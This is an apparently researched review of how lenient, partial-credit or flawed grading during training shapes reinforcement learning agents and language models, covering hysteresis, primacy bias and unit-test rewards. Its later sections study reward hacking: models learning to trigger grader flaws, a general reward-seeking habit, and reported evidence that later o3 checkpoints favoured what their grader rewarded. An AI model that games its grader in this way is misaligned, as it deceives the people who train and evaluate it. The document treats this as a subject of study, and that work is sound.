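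The same remedy should work whether a criterion has tightened or loosened, provided the trainer knows which option the learner has abandoned. Wang and colleagues give the example of software tools that once failed but were later fixed. An agent that learned to avoid such a tool won't use it again unless its trainers make it try.

### Networks that have the data but can't use it

A network can also fail when it has all the experience it needs. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) discuss the hot-stove effect together with another feedback loop, in which a learner gives too much weight to its earliest interactions. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One agent collected 100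 data points and updated its networks on them 100,000 times before starting normal training, with one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

A second experiment used a more realistic setting of nine updates per step, and that agent also performed poorly. The researchers then gave all the data it had collected to a newly initialised copy, which improved rapidly. The failed agent's data had therefore been good enough to learn from, whereas SpireZero had too little data on the restored card.

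Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to periodically reset the last layers of the network, or the whole network if it was small, while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised the average of the middle half of scores from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Deleting the stored experience at each reset badly hurt performance. The reset networks relearned partly from early data, so the harm must have come from what too much training on those data had done to the network, not from the data themselves.

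Long training can cause similar damage, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Wang and colleagues found it in an early version of SpireZero that they had trained with large learning steps. Nearly half of its units had become almost inactive, and the network fit new targets far worse than an untrained one.

They copied this agent's behaviour into a fresh network and continued training with steps that changed the policy about a twentieth as much as usual. After billions of decisions, none of the six resulting networks showed any of these signs. After the update that changed *Forgotten Ritual*, a network with 3.5 billion decisions of training adapted no more slowly than a fresh copy of itself.

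Large steps are harmful partly because the learning signal is noisy. For a skilled agent, two batches of more than 100,000 decisions each produced almost unrelated updates to the network, so a large step changes the network mostly at random. Wang and colleagues trained copies of an Ironclad agent that won 73% of its games for 40 million more decisions, using different step sizes. The usual small steps preserved the win rate, while steps of a typical size for PPO reduced it to between 5% and 11%.

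This experiment is strong evidence that large steps can destroy a skill. The evidence on plasticity is somewhat weaker because it comes from comparing one early agent trained from scratch with networks that began as copies of a trained agent. But SpireZero's small steps did not bring *Forgotten Ritual* back any sooner. An agent that is still able to learn can miss an option because it never tries it.

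### Blurred pictures and scrambled labels

Some effects of early training can persist through long periods of later training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to recognise objects in small, blurred pictures, then trained it on sharp ones for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much worse, making up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp pictures. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, and little or none when it came late in training.

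How well networks recovered depended heavily on what was wrong with their early training. Those that started with upside-down pictures recovered quickly, as did those that started with consistently swapped labels, such as "cat" for every dog. Pictures of pure noise did lasting harm, but less than blurred ones. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns from blurred pictures that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about pictures from noise.

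Of these, the scrambled labels are the most like a lenient criterion, because they change which answers count as correct and leave the pictures intact. They are also much harsher, since they reward wrong answers and reject right ones. Networks recovered from this, which is some reason to expect them to recover from lenient marking. But a lenient criterion could act like blur if it let the network succeed without using fine detail, as the easy polygon pairs seem to have done for people.

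Achille and colleagues traced the damage to which layers a network relies on, by measuring how strongly its output depended on the connections in each layer. This dependence rose quickly early in training and later fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur while the dependence was high. The middle layers mattered most when the network trained on sharp pictures, and the top layer mattered most when it trained on blurred ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network no longer reorganised itself after the switch to sharp pictures.

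A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), fed the left and right halves of each picture into separate pathways of one network. Blurring the right half only early in training permanently reduced the network's use of it. This impairment was greater in deeper networks. The network could still rely on the left half, much as SpireZero could rely on other cards.

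### When an easy first phase leaves a trace

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) analyzes mathematically when the order of training should matter. In its model, a fixed "teacher" network labels examples and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. Each example is a list of numbers, but the teacher uses only some of them, typically half. In easy examples the unused numbers are all zero, and in hard ones they vary as much as the used ones.

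When the student sees each example only once, starting with the easy ones speeds up learning but has little effect on final accuracy. But if the student's initial random weights are large, starting with the hard examples can work better.

The order has no effect if the student trains on each set until it stops improving. The student's error in this model is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and only the last set of examples determines where that point is, so the student ends up there wherever the first phase left it. This argument doesn't depend on what the first phase contained, so it should apply to lenient marking as well as to easy examples.

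To make the first phase leave a trace, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the weights it had produced:

second-phase loss = error on the new examples + (γ/2) × (distance from the old weights)²

With a single weight w, suppose that the error in the second phase is ½(w − 1)², so the best value is 1, but the first phase left the weight at 3. The student then settles at

w = (1 + 3γ)/(1 + γ)

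It reaches 1 when γ = 0, and the first phase has no lasting effect. When γ = 1, it stops at 2, halfway between the two.

Such a trace can be useful. When only a small share of the numbers mattered, easy examples helped the student learn which ones to ignore, and the penalty preserved that knowledge during the hard phase. The improvement was small if there were too few easy examples, because the penalty held the student near a poor first solution. When more than half of the numbers mattered, splitting the training into phases could do harm. Saglietti and colleagues cite in support Pashler and Mozer's experiments, in which fading helped people only when the pictures varied in irrelevant ways.

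The theory assumes that there is a single lowest point and that someone else supplies the examples, which limits what it implies for other learners. Deep networks don't have a single lowest point, so a phase can leave a trace without any penalty, as the early blur did. SpireZero's choices determine what it learns from, so an early change in its preferences can last simply because it changes the later data.

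### The same text in a different order

Language models learn from text that someone else has chosen, so the effect of order is easier to isolate. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs. They also trained a model with a billion parameters on the random and verb-variety orders.

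For the smallest models, the researchers took 14 measurements of the network's weights at many points in training and used a statistical model to sort these points into five phases. Models trained in all four orders went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. With only five phases, smaller differences in how the models developed could easily go unnoticed.

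The order did affect some final abilities. Models trained in the verb order were about 9 percentage points better on average at one kind of question grammar, though the 410-million-parameter model showed no benefit. Those trained in the word-frequency order were about 14 points worse on phrases such as "at most". Models of up to 160 million parameters also showed signs of instability late in training when the order was random, but not when it was sorted. These differences mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters.

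Reversing the verb order removed much of its advantage in accuracy, but this doesn't show that the early text had a lasting effect, because the models also differed in the text they were trained on last. Sorting the text also changed the order of its sources. The word-frequency order, for instance, put a lot of computer code near the beginning. The criterion never changed in these runs, since the models always had to predict the exact next token.

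### Preventing a collapse and undoing one

If a lenient phase has left an agent with almost no variation, restoring that variation when the criterion tightens can take much more exploration than preventing the loss would have. Hwang and Hwang (2026) show this in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* for models that train without correct answers and earn reward when their answers agree with one another. Such training tends to collapse the policy onto a single answer.

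In their simplest model, the policy chooses among n answers, and an exploration term of strength c pulls it towards equal probabilities. Suppose that one answer starts with a share M of the probability and the others share the rest equally. If M is below one half, the policy avoids collapse when

c > n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

The right-hand side is greatest at M = ½. If the leading answer already has half the probability or more, the trainer has to exceed that maximum, n/(4(n − 1)), however large the lead is. For ten answers, the requirements are:

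| Starting share of the leading answer | Exploration needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (all equal) | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

Undoing a collapse therefore takes almost three times as much exploration as keeping an even policy from collapsing. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as its current settings.

Hwang and Hwang found the same effect in a small language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. In four runs, they slowly lowered the exploration strength from a level that kept the answers varied, and the model collapsed at strengths between 0.10 and 0.12. In four others, they started with a collapsed model and raised the strength, but the answers became varied again only at about 0.24.

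The effect also depends on how the trainer adds exploration and on the optimiser, the procedure that turns the learning signal into changes in the network. In one simulation, exploration was a separate mixing step after each update. With SGD, a simple optimiser, preventing collapse required a mixing strength of 0.024 and undoing it required 0.038. With Adam, which rescales its steps according to the recent size of the signal, the two thresholds were nearly identical, at 0.01378 and 0.01381.

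That doesn't mean Adam removes hysteresis in general. The simulation with Adam also normalised the rewards, so the optimiser was not the only change. Hysteresis persisted in the language model, which was trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, but its training objective included exploration.

In these experiments, the answer the agent had collapsed onto kept earning reward. After a criterion tightens, that answer would stop earning reward, so the agent could escape it more easily. But exploration in this model doesn't favor any answer, so it can only keep the alternatives available. The stricter criterion still has to reward the right one when the agent tries it.

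## Language models given partial credit before full marks

Programming allows an unusually direct test of leniency because researchers can keep the problems the same and change only the reward for a partly working program. A language model writes a program, and a computer runs it on a set of unit tests, each of which checks the output for one input. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests the program passes, so passing 6 out of 10 gives a reward of 0.6. The pass-rate reward is a lenient criterion because it gives partial credit.

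### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four programs that pass 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 10 tests.

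| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.34 |

Under the binary reward, all four programs earn the same, so the model learns nothing from them. The pass-rate reward still ranks them.

If the last program passed all ten tests, the binary reward would reinforce it (+1.73) and penalise the other three (−0.58 each). The pass-rate reward would reinforce both that program (+1.42) and the one that passed only six tests (+0.34). So partial credit still encourages some wrong programs even when the model has found a right one.

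A group of answers gives no signal when all of them pass or all fail, which is common on hard problems. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the chance of this as qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ, where G is the number of answers in the group and q is the chance that one answer passes. With eight answers, the chance is 43% when q is 10%, 66% when q is 5%, and over 99% when q is 0.1%.

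### A task the model could not start

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, switched from lenient to strict scoring on puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions. In the family of puzzles they studied most, a program had to accept only robots whose tape contained a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

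Training from scratch with a binary reward, given only when a program passed every test, failed because no program ever earned it. Training on the pass rate alone made some progress but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. Sun and colleagues then continued training that model with the binary reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct, and then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

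Rare success is enough to explain the long plateau, though the plateau could also mean the model had to unlearn habits from the lenient phase. Each training step used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce less than one correct program per step. When the same model learned to simulate bouncing balls under the binary reward alone, it also plateaued before improving sharply around step 200.

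The lenient phase also helped on a puzzle family that the model could occasionally solve from the start. With strict training from scratch, the model improved slowly and sometimes slipped back. It improved faster and more steadily when strict training followed 100 steps of partial credit. On a harder family, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed but never produced a full solution.

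Sun and colleagues also got the model started without partial credit, by training it on easier puzzles and then on a related family about matching colour patterns. It went on to master the original puzzles almost completely. Replacing the colour-matching stage with similarly difficult puzzles about treating colours as binary numbers didn't help. An easy task can therefore replace a lenient criterion, but only if the trainer can find one that teaches the right skill.

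### Problems the model could already solve

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tried the same switch on ordinary programming problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 3,521 problems and tested it on 403 others. One run used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 of 768 steps and the binary reward for the rest.

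The table shows pass@1, the chance that a single answer is fully correct, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is fully correct.

| Reward during training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate, then binary | 40.6% | 57.8% |
| Pass rate throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |

The lenient start had no visible effect on either score. The 0.2-point difference in pass@16 is less than one problem out of 403. Partial credit sped up learning at first, but that advantage faded as training went on.

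The early advantage was also weaker under RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that this division amplifies small amounts of partial credit. If one program passes a single test out of ten and three others pass none, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, the same as a perfect program would get in its place. RLOO would give it an advantage of 0.1, compared with 1 for the perfect program.

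### When partial credit matters

Sun's model started with no successes to learn from, while Li's could already solve many of its problems and so could learn from the binary reward. Leniency seems to matter when a model almost never earns the strict reward, and otherwise to make little difference to the final result.

An experiment on a single competition maths problem shows both situations. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) first trained one model towards or away from the correct answer to give it different starting chances of solving the problem. They then used either a strict reward for the final answer or partial credit for five steps of the solution.

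| Chance of a correct answer before training | After strict reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Partial credit made an enormous difference in the middle row and almost none in the last. In the first row, the model learned to earn about 0.6 in partial credit but never gave the correct answer. The experiment trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it shows what partial credit can help a model start learning but doesn't measure how well the skill carries over to other problems.

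Rare success isn't the only condition, though. In Li's experiment, 774 of the training problems remained unsolved under both rewards, even with 16 attempts at each. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from on many of these problems but didn't lead to full solutions. One possible reason is too little repetition. Li's model trained on each problem about 14 times on average, whereas Sun's trained on each puzzle about 36 times before its breakthrough, and all of those puzzles required a similar trick. Another possible reason is that passing more tests may not bring a program closer to being right.

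### Keeping partial credit to the end

Li and colleagues compared the binary reward with the pass rate throughout training in four settings. Pass@16 was lower with the pass rate in all four.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary / pass rate | Pass@16, binary / pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
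| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

In three of the four settings, single answers were about as good under either reward, but repeated attempts solved fewer problems after training with the pass-rate reward. The run that switched to the binary reward didn't have this deficit. If the early partial credit had narrowed the model's range of solutions, 512 steps with the binary reward were enough to restore it.

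To find out why partial credit didn't help more, Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems on which every answer in a group had failed. They made one small training update from each group and measured whether it made a known correct program more likely. On average, the update had almost no effect, because some answers in a group pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away.

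In one problem, programs had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests, but the huge numbers made it too slow to pass the rest. Another program took a sounder approach but failed more tests because of a mistake. The first program therefore earned a higher pass-rate reward, although the second was closer to a real solution.

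Li and colleagues asked another language model to sort the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that took a wrong approach, such as a shortcut that only suited the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36% of these, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. This figure stayed between 29% and 37% when they changed the instructions or the judging model. In 57% of all groups, a program with a wrong approach was rewarded while a repairable one was penalised, but that estimate fell as low as 22% with other instructions and judges.

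This explains why partial credit helped so little, but it explains less well why partial credit lowered pass@16. When every program in a group fails, the binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from, so the weak update from partial credit is hardly worse. The harm may come from groups that contain a correct program, where partial credit can still make a wrong one more likely, as in the example with four programs.

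Partial credit can also reward answers that are close but not exact. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quote and gave partial credit for similar text. With partial credit, a model that started with a 0.5% chance of producing the quote reached a success rate of nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the strict reward. But when the model had already learned the quote fairly well, partial credit led to fewer exact matches than the strict reward.

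There is a better case for keeping partial credit when the grader is unreliable. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained models to follow instructions using a checklist, with another model judging each requirement separately. Averaging many judgments reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it also rewards incomplete answers. They prove that, if the judge's mistakes are independent, the checklist gives at least as accurate a learning signal for a wrong answer as a single overall verdict when

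(f + a × s)² + 1/(4K) ≤ F

Here s is the share of the K requirements that the answer meets, f is the chance that the judge approves an unmet requirement, a is how much more often it approves met requirements than unmet ones, and F is the chance that it wrongly approves the answer when giving a single overall verdict.

Suppose there are ten requirements, with f = 0.1, a = 0.8 and F = 0.2. The left side is 0.14 for an answer that meets three requirements, so the guarantee holds. It is 0.70 for an answer that meets nine. Partial credit distorts the signal most when an answer is nearly complete, which is a reason to drop it late in training. Unit tests also have little of this random error to average away, so programmers benefit less.

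### Dense rewards over many runs

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit much more thoroughly in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, with 1,668 training runs on six models. They trained the models on maths problems and added credit for individual parts of a solution to the usual reward for a correct final answer. To calculate the credit, they cut each solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each point. A part earned credit if it increased the share of these continuations that reached the right answer.

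On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this partial-credit reward finished 1.5 percentage points ahead of the plain binary reward after the same number of training updates. But the extra continuations made up 91% of all the text the model generated. When both methods could generate the same amount of text, partial credit finished 14.3 points behind, and with equal training time it finished 7.8 points behind.

These losses don't apply directly to code, because a computer can count passed tests without generating more text. The study is still a reason to be cautious about small differences. Singh and colleagues needed 60 pairs of runs to measure a gain of 0.8 points from another method, whereas Li and colleagues report no range across repeated runs. The drop of about 2 points in pass@16 is more convincing because it appeared in all four settings, although all four used the same test problems.

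The other method kept the success criterion the same but chose problems of more suitable difficulty. Singh and colleagues trained models on problems they were predicted to solve about half the time. This helped two of the six models, mainly by avoiding problems that were too hard. In a longer run on the smaller of the two, a lead of 1.9 points shrank to 0.5 after twice as much training, so this advantage also seems to have been mostly a head start.

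Partial credit did better than a binary reward in *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a study of agents that complete tasks over several turns. Over five runs, the binary reward lowered the average score from about 0.52 to 0.48, while partial credit shared evenly across the turns raised it to 0.56. A version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over the binary reward. The study attributes the benefit to partial credit providing some signal in groups where every attempt would otherwise count as a failure, which fits Sun's and Clay's experiments.

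### Partial credit with a strict condition

A trainer can also be lenient about unfinished work while staying strict about damage. Mehta and colleagues did this when they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large open model, to make changes to existing software. Some tests checked the requested feature and others checked that everything else still worked:

reward = share of new-feature tests passed, if all existing-behaviour tests pass; otherwise 0

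A program that passes 3 of 12 new-feature tests scores 0.25. A program that passes all 12 but breaks one existing feature scores 0, so the model can't make up for breaking an existing feature by adding more new ones.

After this training, the model fully solved 43.4% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of large software features, up from 31.0% before, and it improved on all five other benchmarks. Its failed attempts on DeepSWE before training had typically passed 86% of the new-feature tests. If partial credit teaches a model to settle for nearly finished work, this training should have made that habit worse.

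In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. In another task, the original model stopped a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. The trained model first noted what it had to keep, then found another solution.

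Mehta and colleagues chose these examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples show it at its best. The researchers also report no comparison with a binary reward or with partial credit that lacked the strict condition. The results show that a model can become more thorough under partial credit, but they don't show how much the strict condition contributed.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) made that second comparison in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. Their software agent earned small rewards along the way for things like correctly formatted actions. When these rewards always counted, the share of tasks in which the agent submitted any work fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. When the agent lost these rewards for submitting nothing or an empty change, the share rose to 93.8% by step 75.

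However, although this condition prevented a collapse, the agent solved only 0.2% of the tasks both before and after training with it. Submitting a correct change was much harder than submitting any change, and the agent may have had too few correct changes to learn from.

### Habits that test scores can miss

Two models with the same pass rate can write very different code. Li's tests allowed every program at least 10 seconds, even if a good solution needed only a fraction of a second. A model could therefore keep using slow, brute-force methods and still pass many of the tests. Pass@16 gives some idea of how varied a model's successful attempts are, but it does not measure whether its programs are efficient, readable or full of special cases.

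Li and colleagues sorted programs by approach only for the run that used partial credit. Doing the same for the final programs from the strict run and the run that switched could reveal a lasting difference. Comparing running times and the number of distinct methods per problem would also help.

The clearest sign of a leftover habit comes from a model that learned to reason in Japanese. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) first gave the model separate credit for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. He then switched to a strict reward that required a correct answer in an exact format. The model's earlier answers no longer qualified, so rewards turned negative at the switch and then recovered.

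The finished model began 85% of its reasoning traces with the odd question of whether it was allowed to solve this type of problem. Jinnai suspects that this habit started in the lenient phase, when reasoning had to be at least 10 tokens long to earn any reward. The question was an easy way to reach that length, and it didn't stop the model from answering correctly later, so the strict reward did little to discourage it.

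This is only a hypothesis, because Jinnai didn't train a comparison model under the strict reward alone or report how common the question was when the reward changed. The model also learned from translated examples before either reward, and the habit could have begun there. If Jinnai is right, tightening a criterion may remove the habits that cause failures but leave the harmless ones, which a comparison based only on correct answers would miss.

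## Language models trained by graders that pass wrong answers

Jinnai made the reward lenient on purpose, as trainers do when they give partial credit for code. A grader can also be lenient by mistake, when a flaw makes it accept work it should reject. The trainer may not find the flaw until the model has learned from it.

### Malformed commands that still worked

A language model edits software by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed text format to run a command or change a file. A program called a parser extracts the command from the text. Many parsers repair small formatting mistakes without reporting them. This makes the success criterion in training lenient, because an attempt full of malformed commands can still earn full reward.

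In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) exposed this problem by repeatedly training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the same 160 programming tasks. The model had already solved each task at least once in four tries, so a sound training method should have brought it close to 100%. They began with a public method in which the surrounding software returned a hint after a malformed command and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeded, training reinforced the malformed command along with the rest of the attempt. They made the rule stricter in steps, with a separate run for each.

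| Rule | Average reward on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| A malformed command brings a hint, and the attempt continues | Rose to about 70%, collapsed by epoch 11 |
| No reward if the command is invalid after parsing | Levelled off at 74.5%, began to collapse at epoch 42 |
| No reward if the model's raw text is malformed, even if the parser can repair it | Held at about 80%, peaked at 87.3%, never collapsed |
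| The same rule, after fixes to the training system | 93.0% in epochs 100 to 150, 95.8% in epochs 200 to 230 |

The second rule still missed some mistakes because it checked commands only after the parser had repaired them. It missed six of the 13 kinds of malformed output that Liu and colleagues tried. The second run also differed from the first in other ways, such as requiring the model to submit its work explicitly, so comparing the second rule with the third is a better test of the effect of leniency about format. The system fixes did not remove the need for a strict rule, since runs with the first two rules still collapsed after them.

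The collapses probably happened because a parser can repair only small mistakes. Those mistakes aren't penalized, but once they grow past what the parser can handle, attempts start to fail. Each run kept the same rule throughout, so the experiment shows what leniency does while it lasts, but not whether a model with the habit of producing malformed output would lose it under a strict rule.

### How a habit spreads without earning anything

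A malformed command earns no reward of its own. To spread, it only has to turn up more often in attempts that succeed than in attempts that fail. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this with a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. They describe such changes in language models with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970:

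ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s scores one attempt for the trait, for example 1 if it contains a malformed command and 0 if it doesn't. T is the average of s over everything the model might write, and ΔT is how much one training update changes T. The weight ω is an attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. E is an average over the model's attempts before the update. The last term covers changes in a given attempt's score, and it is zero here because a malformed command is malformed whichever version of the model writes it.

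Multiplying the old probabilities by ω gives the new ones, so the average trait score after the update is E[ωs]. The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1. The change in the average score is therefore E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s.

Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 attempts contain malformed commands, and that 15 of those 20 succeed, compared with 35 of the other 80. An update makes every successful attempt 10% more likely and every failed one 10% less likely. The share of malformed attempts becomes

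(15 × 1.1 + 5 × 0.9)/100 = 21%

The covariance is 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01, so the trait's share rises by one percentage point in a single update. If 10 of the 20 malformed attempts and 40 of the other 80 had succeeded, the share would have stayed at 20%. A parser that repairs every mistake therefore removes the penalty that would otherwise keep mistakes rare, but doesn't itself make them spread. They can then spread by accompanying success or by chance.

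A strict grader would lower the share of malformed answers instead of raising it. In the first example, it would fail all 20 malformed attempts, leaving 35 successes. If the update again made each success 10% more likely, each failure would have to become about 5% less likely to compensate, and the malformed share would fall to 18.9%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, the researchers checked how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer. Two of three runs at 75%, two of three at 90% and one of three at 50% followed almost every wrong hint. None of the runs at 10% or 25% did,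 and neither did a model trained without hints, which answered 99% of unhinted questions correctly.

The grader in this experiment made no mistakes, but it rewarded correct answers that the model had reached by relying on hints. This was enough to build a habit that failed once the hints were wrong. The runs that escaped this habit at 75% and 90% may have learned the arithmetic before they came to rely on the hints, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

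The equation's estimates matched the measured changes to within 0.016 on average. Because the equation is true by definition and uses probabilities from after the update, the match mainly shows that researchers can estimate the covariance from a limited sample of answers. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and can't forecast a whole training run.

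### When every attempt has the habit

If all 100 attempts are malformed, s is the same for all of them and the covariance is zero. A strict grader would then fail every attempt and have no better one to reward, so a learner that no longer varies its attempts gets stuck.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation that can make forecasts. For a behaviour that appears in a share π of attempts, the log odds L change at the rate

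dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where g is the difference in average advantage between attempts with and without the behaviour, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. The product π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half the attempts have the behaviour but only 0.0099 when 99% do. For the same g, a repaired grader would therefore push against the widespread habit about 25 times more weakly. GRPO partly makes up for this, because a lone success in a group of failures gets a very large advantage.

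A version of this equation for the reward itself, with its constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also finds that the approach accurately predicts how changes to the reward function suppress misbehaviour. A trainer who catches a bad habit early can therefore expect a better grader to reduce it.

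A model might learn a more general habit of working out what its grader accepts and aiming for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This habit could survive the repair of any single flaw in the grader, because the model would still look for others. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because it earns reward in every task while a particular trick works in only a few.

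Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let trainers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of only its symptoms.

The evidence on whether training makes real models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training more strongly favored what they had been taught their grader would reward. But vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

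### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Training with imperfect graders often works well, so not every flaw in a grader creates a habit. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of graders that make mistakes and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a grader passes and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it fails. If the mistakes are random, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference is

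J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates, J, is 0.7. Right answers still get more reward on average, but the training signal is only 70% as strong as with a perfect grader. At J = 0 the grader's verdicts carry no information, and below zero it passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

Some models still learn well when many of the rewards are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% under an accurate grader. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. The formula alone therefore doesn't predict which models will learn despite wrong rewards.

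Grading errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous than random ones. When a grader passed any answer that contained a particular word, a model's final accuracy on arithmetic problems was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model did not learn to exploit it. The Price equation explains the difference. Random errors favor no particular trait, so their covariance with any trait is zero on average, but a reliable flaw rewards the behavior that triggers it.

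Tests that are merely too loose have had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues found that on 5,351 of 17,861 programming tasks, a plausible but wrong fix could earn full reward. When they strengthened weak tests, the model did better on unseen tasks, even though its measured score on the training tasks was lower. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which loose tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The harm from loose tests probably depends on whether the wrong programs they accept share a trick the model can repeat.

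Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, make the strongest case for tolerating imperfect graders in everyday practice. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various cheaper models as graders, and had three leading models score the results. Models trained with one inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only 1 point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. Training with Gemma achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the leading models.

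Training with a very weak grader could still make a model worse. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, finished well below its starting level after training with one such grader, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same grader improved on the hardest medical questions. An 8-billion-parameter model that graded itself also got worse, although its verdicts agreed with those of the leading models about as well as Gemma 4 26B's did. It may have learned to trigger errors in its own grading, but Plesner and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

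The graders in these studies made mistakes throughout training. If a model can learn well despite random mistakes for that long, a short early period of them should do little lasting harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to mistakes the model has learned to exploit.

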